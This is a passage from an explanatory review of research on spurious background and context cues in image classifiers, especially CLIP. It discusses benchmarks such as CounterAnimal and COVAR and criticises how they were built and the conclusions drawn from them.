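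Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, instead used a segmentation model to separate each object from its background, then classified the object alone. Accuracy came close to 100% on Waterbirds and reached 100% on UrbanCars, which suggests that current image models recognise these objects easily. However, one of their two rules for picking the object chooses the cut-out that makes the correct label most probable. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct label, and with only two classes and several cut-outs to choose from, even a mediocre classifier could score well under it.

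CLIP did less well in other tests. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), it had to tell spiders from crabs and got only about 42% of spiders on beaches right, which is worse than guessing. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which CLIP responds strongly to the wrong thing. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better still, but ambiguous words such as "crane" and text inside images caused more trouble. A background test like Waterbirds would not detect either problem.

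For text, both Gourabathina et al. and *Let Samples Speak* still use BERT on CivilComments. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, so their results are weak evidence about how a current language model would treat comments that mention a demographic identity.

### Cues learned from the web

A network trained on ImageNet learns the correlations in ImageNet's photographs. CLIP learns from captioned web images, where other correlations may be stronger. A test built from images that ImageNet networks misclassify will therefore reveal the spurious cues those networks use, and CLIP may score well on it while relying on different ones. CLIP's training data may also include the test images.

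The two sets of cues do overlap. *Spuriosity Rankings* measured how much each of 89 models depended on spurious cues in each ImageNet class. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.69, which leaves about half the variation unshared. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to a background region in images of loggerhead turtles lowered accuracy by 74 points for a ResNet-50, 54 for CLIP and 31 for another vision transformer, although some networks may just tolerate noise better. Many cues also come from ordinary life. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers differed by 62 points depending on whether a baby was present.

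Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, made a dataset, CounterAnimal, specifically to expose CLIP's cues:

1. Download recent photographs of animals from the nature site iNaturalist and remove unclear ones.
2. Label each photograph's background by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
3. Have one CLIP model choose among ImageNet's 1,000 class names.
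4. Keep the animals for which accuracy varies by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Put the background with the highest accuracy in the "easy" set and the one with the lowest in the "hard" set.

CounterAnimal is a selectively sampled benchmark of 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model used for selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

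All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison did worse on the hard set. The table shows some of them.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

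Larger networks and better-filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not. Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the ImageNet networks are more robust to these cues.

That comparison is unfair because choosing the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst exaggerates the drop for that model and probably for related models. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified. Neither dataset can show which kind of model relies less on spurious cues overall.

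### Whether the background causes the drop

The easy and hard photographs differ in more than background. For example, a flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in water is usually standing. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate the effects of such differences for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. They hid one region of the image at a time, measured how much the match with the predicted label weakened, and checked whether the most important regions were on the animal or in the background.

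The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% and 7.26% to the background. If these are shares of the errors, the background explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may underestimate the background's role, because a model can rely mainly on the animal and still use the background to distinguish two similar species.

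Agarwal and colleagues responded by returning to constructed images. To build their dataset, COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 backgrounds. The same CLIP model was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the edited images than on the original photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others.

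A fall of that size suggests that backgrounds matter more than the analysis of CounterAnimal implied, unless the editing made the objects harder to recognise. Agarwal (2026) reports in a supplement that people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, but changes that people overlook may still affect a network. COVAR also puts every object on all 20 backgrounds, which produces unlikely combinations such as airships in kitchens. Accuracy on such images is a poor guide to accuracy on the photographs people take.
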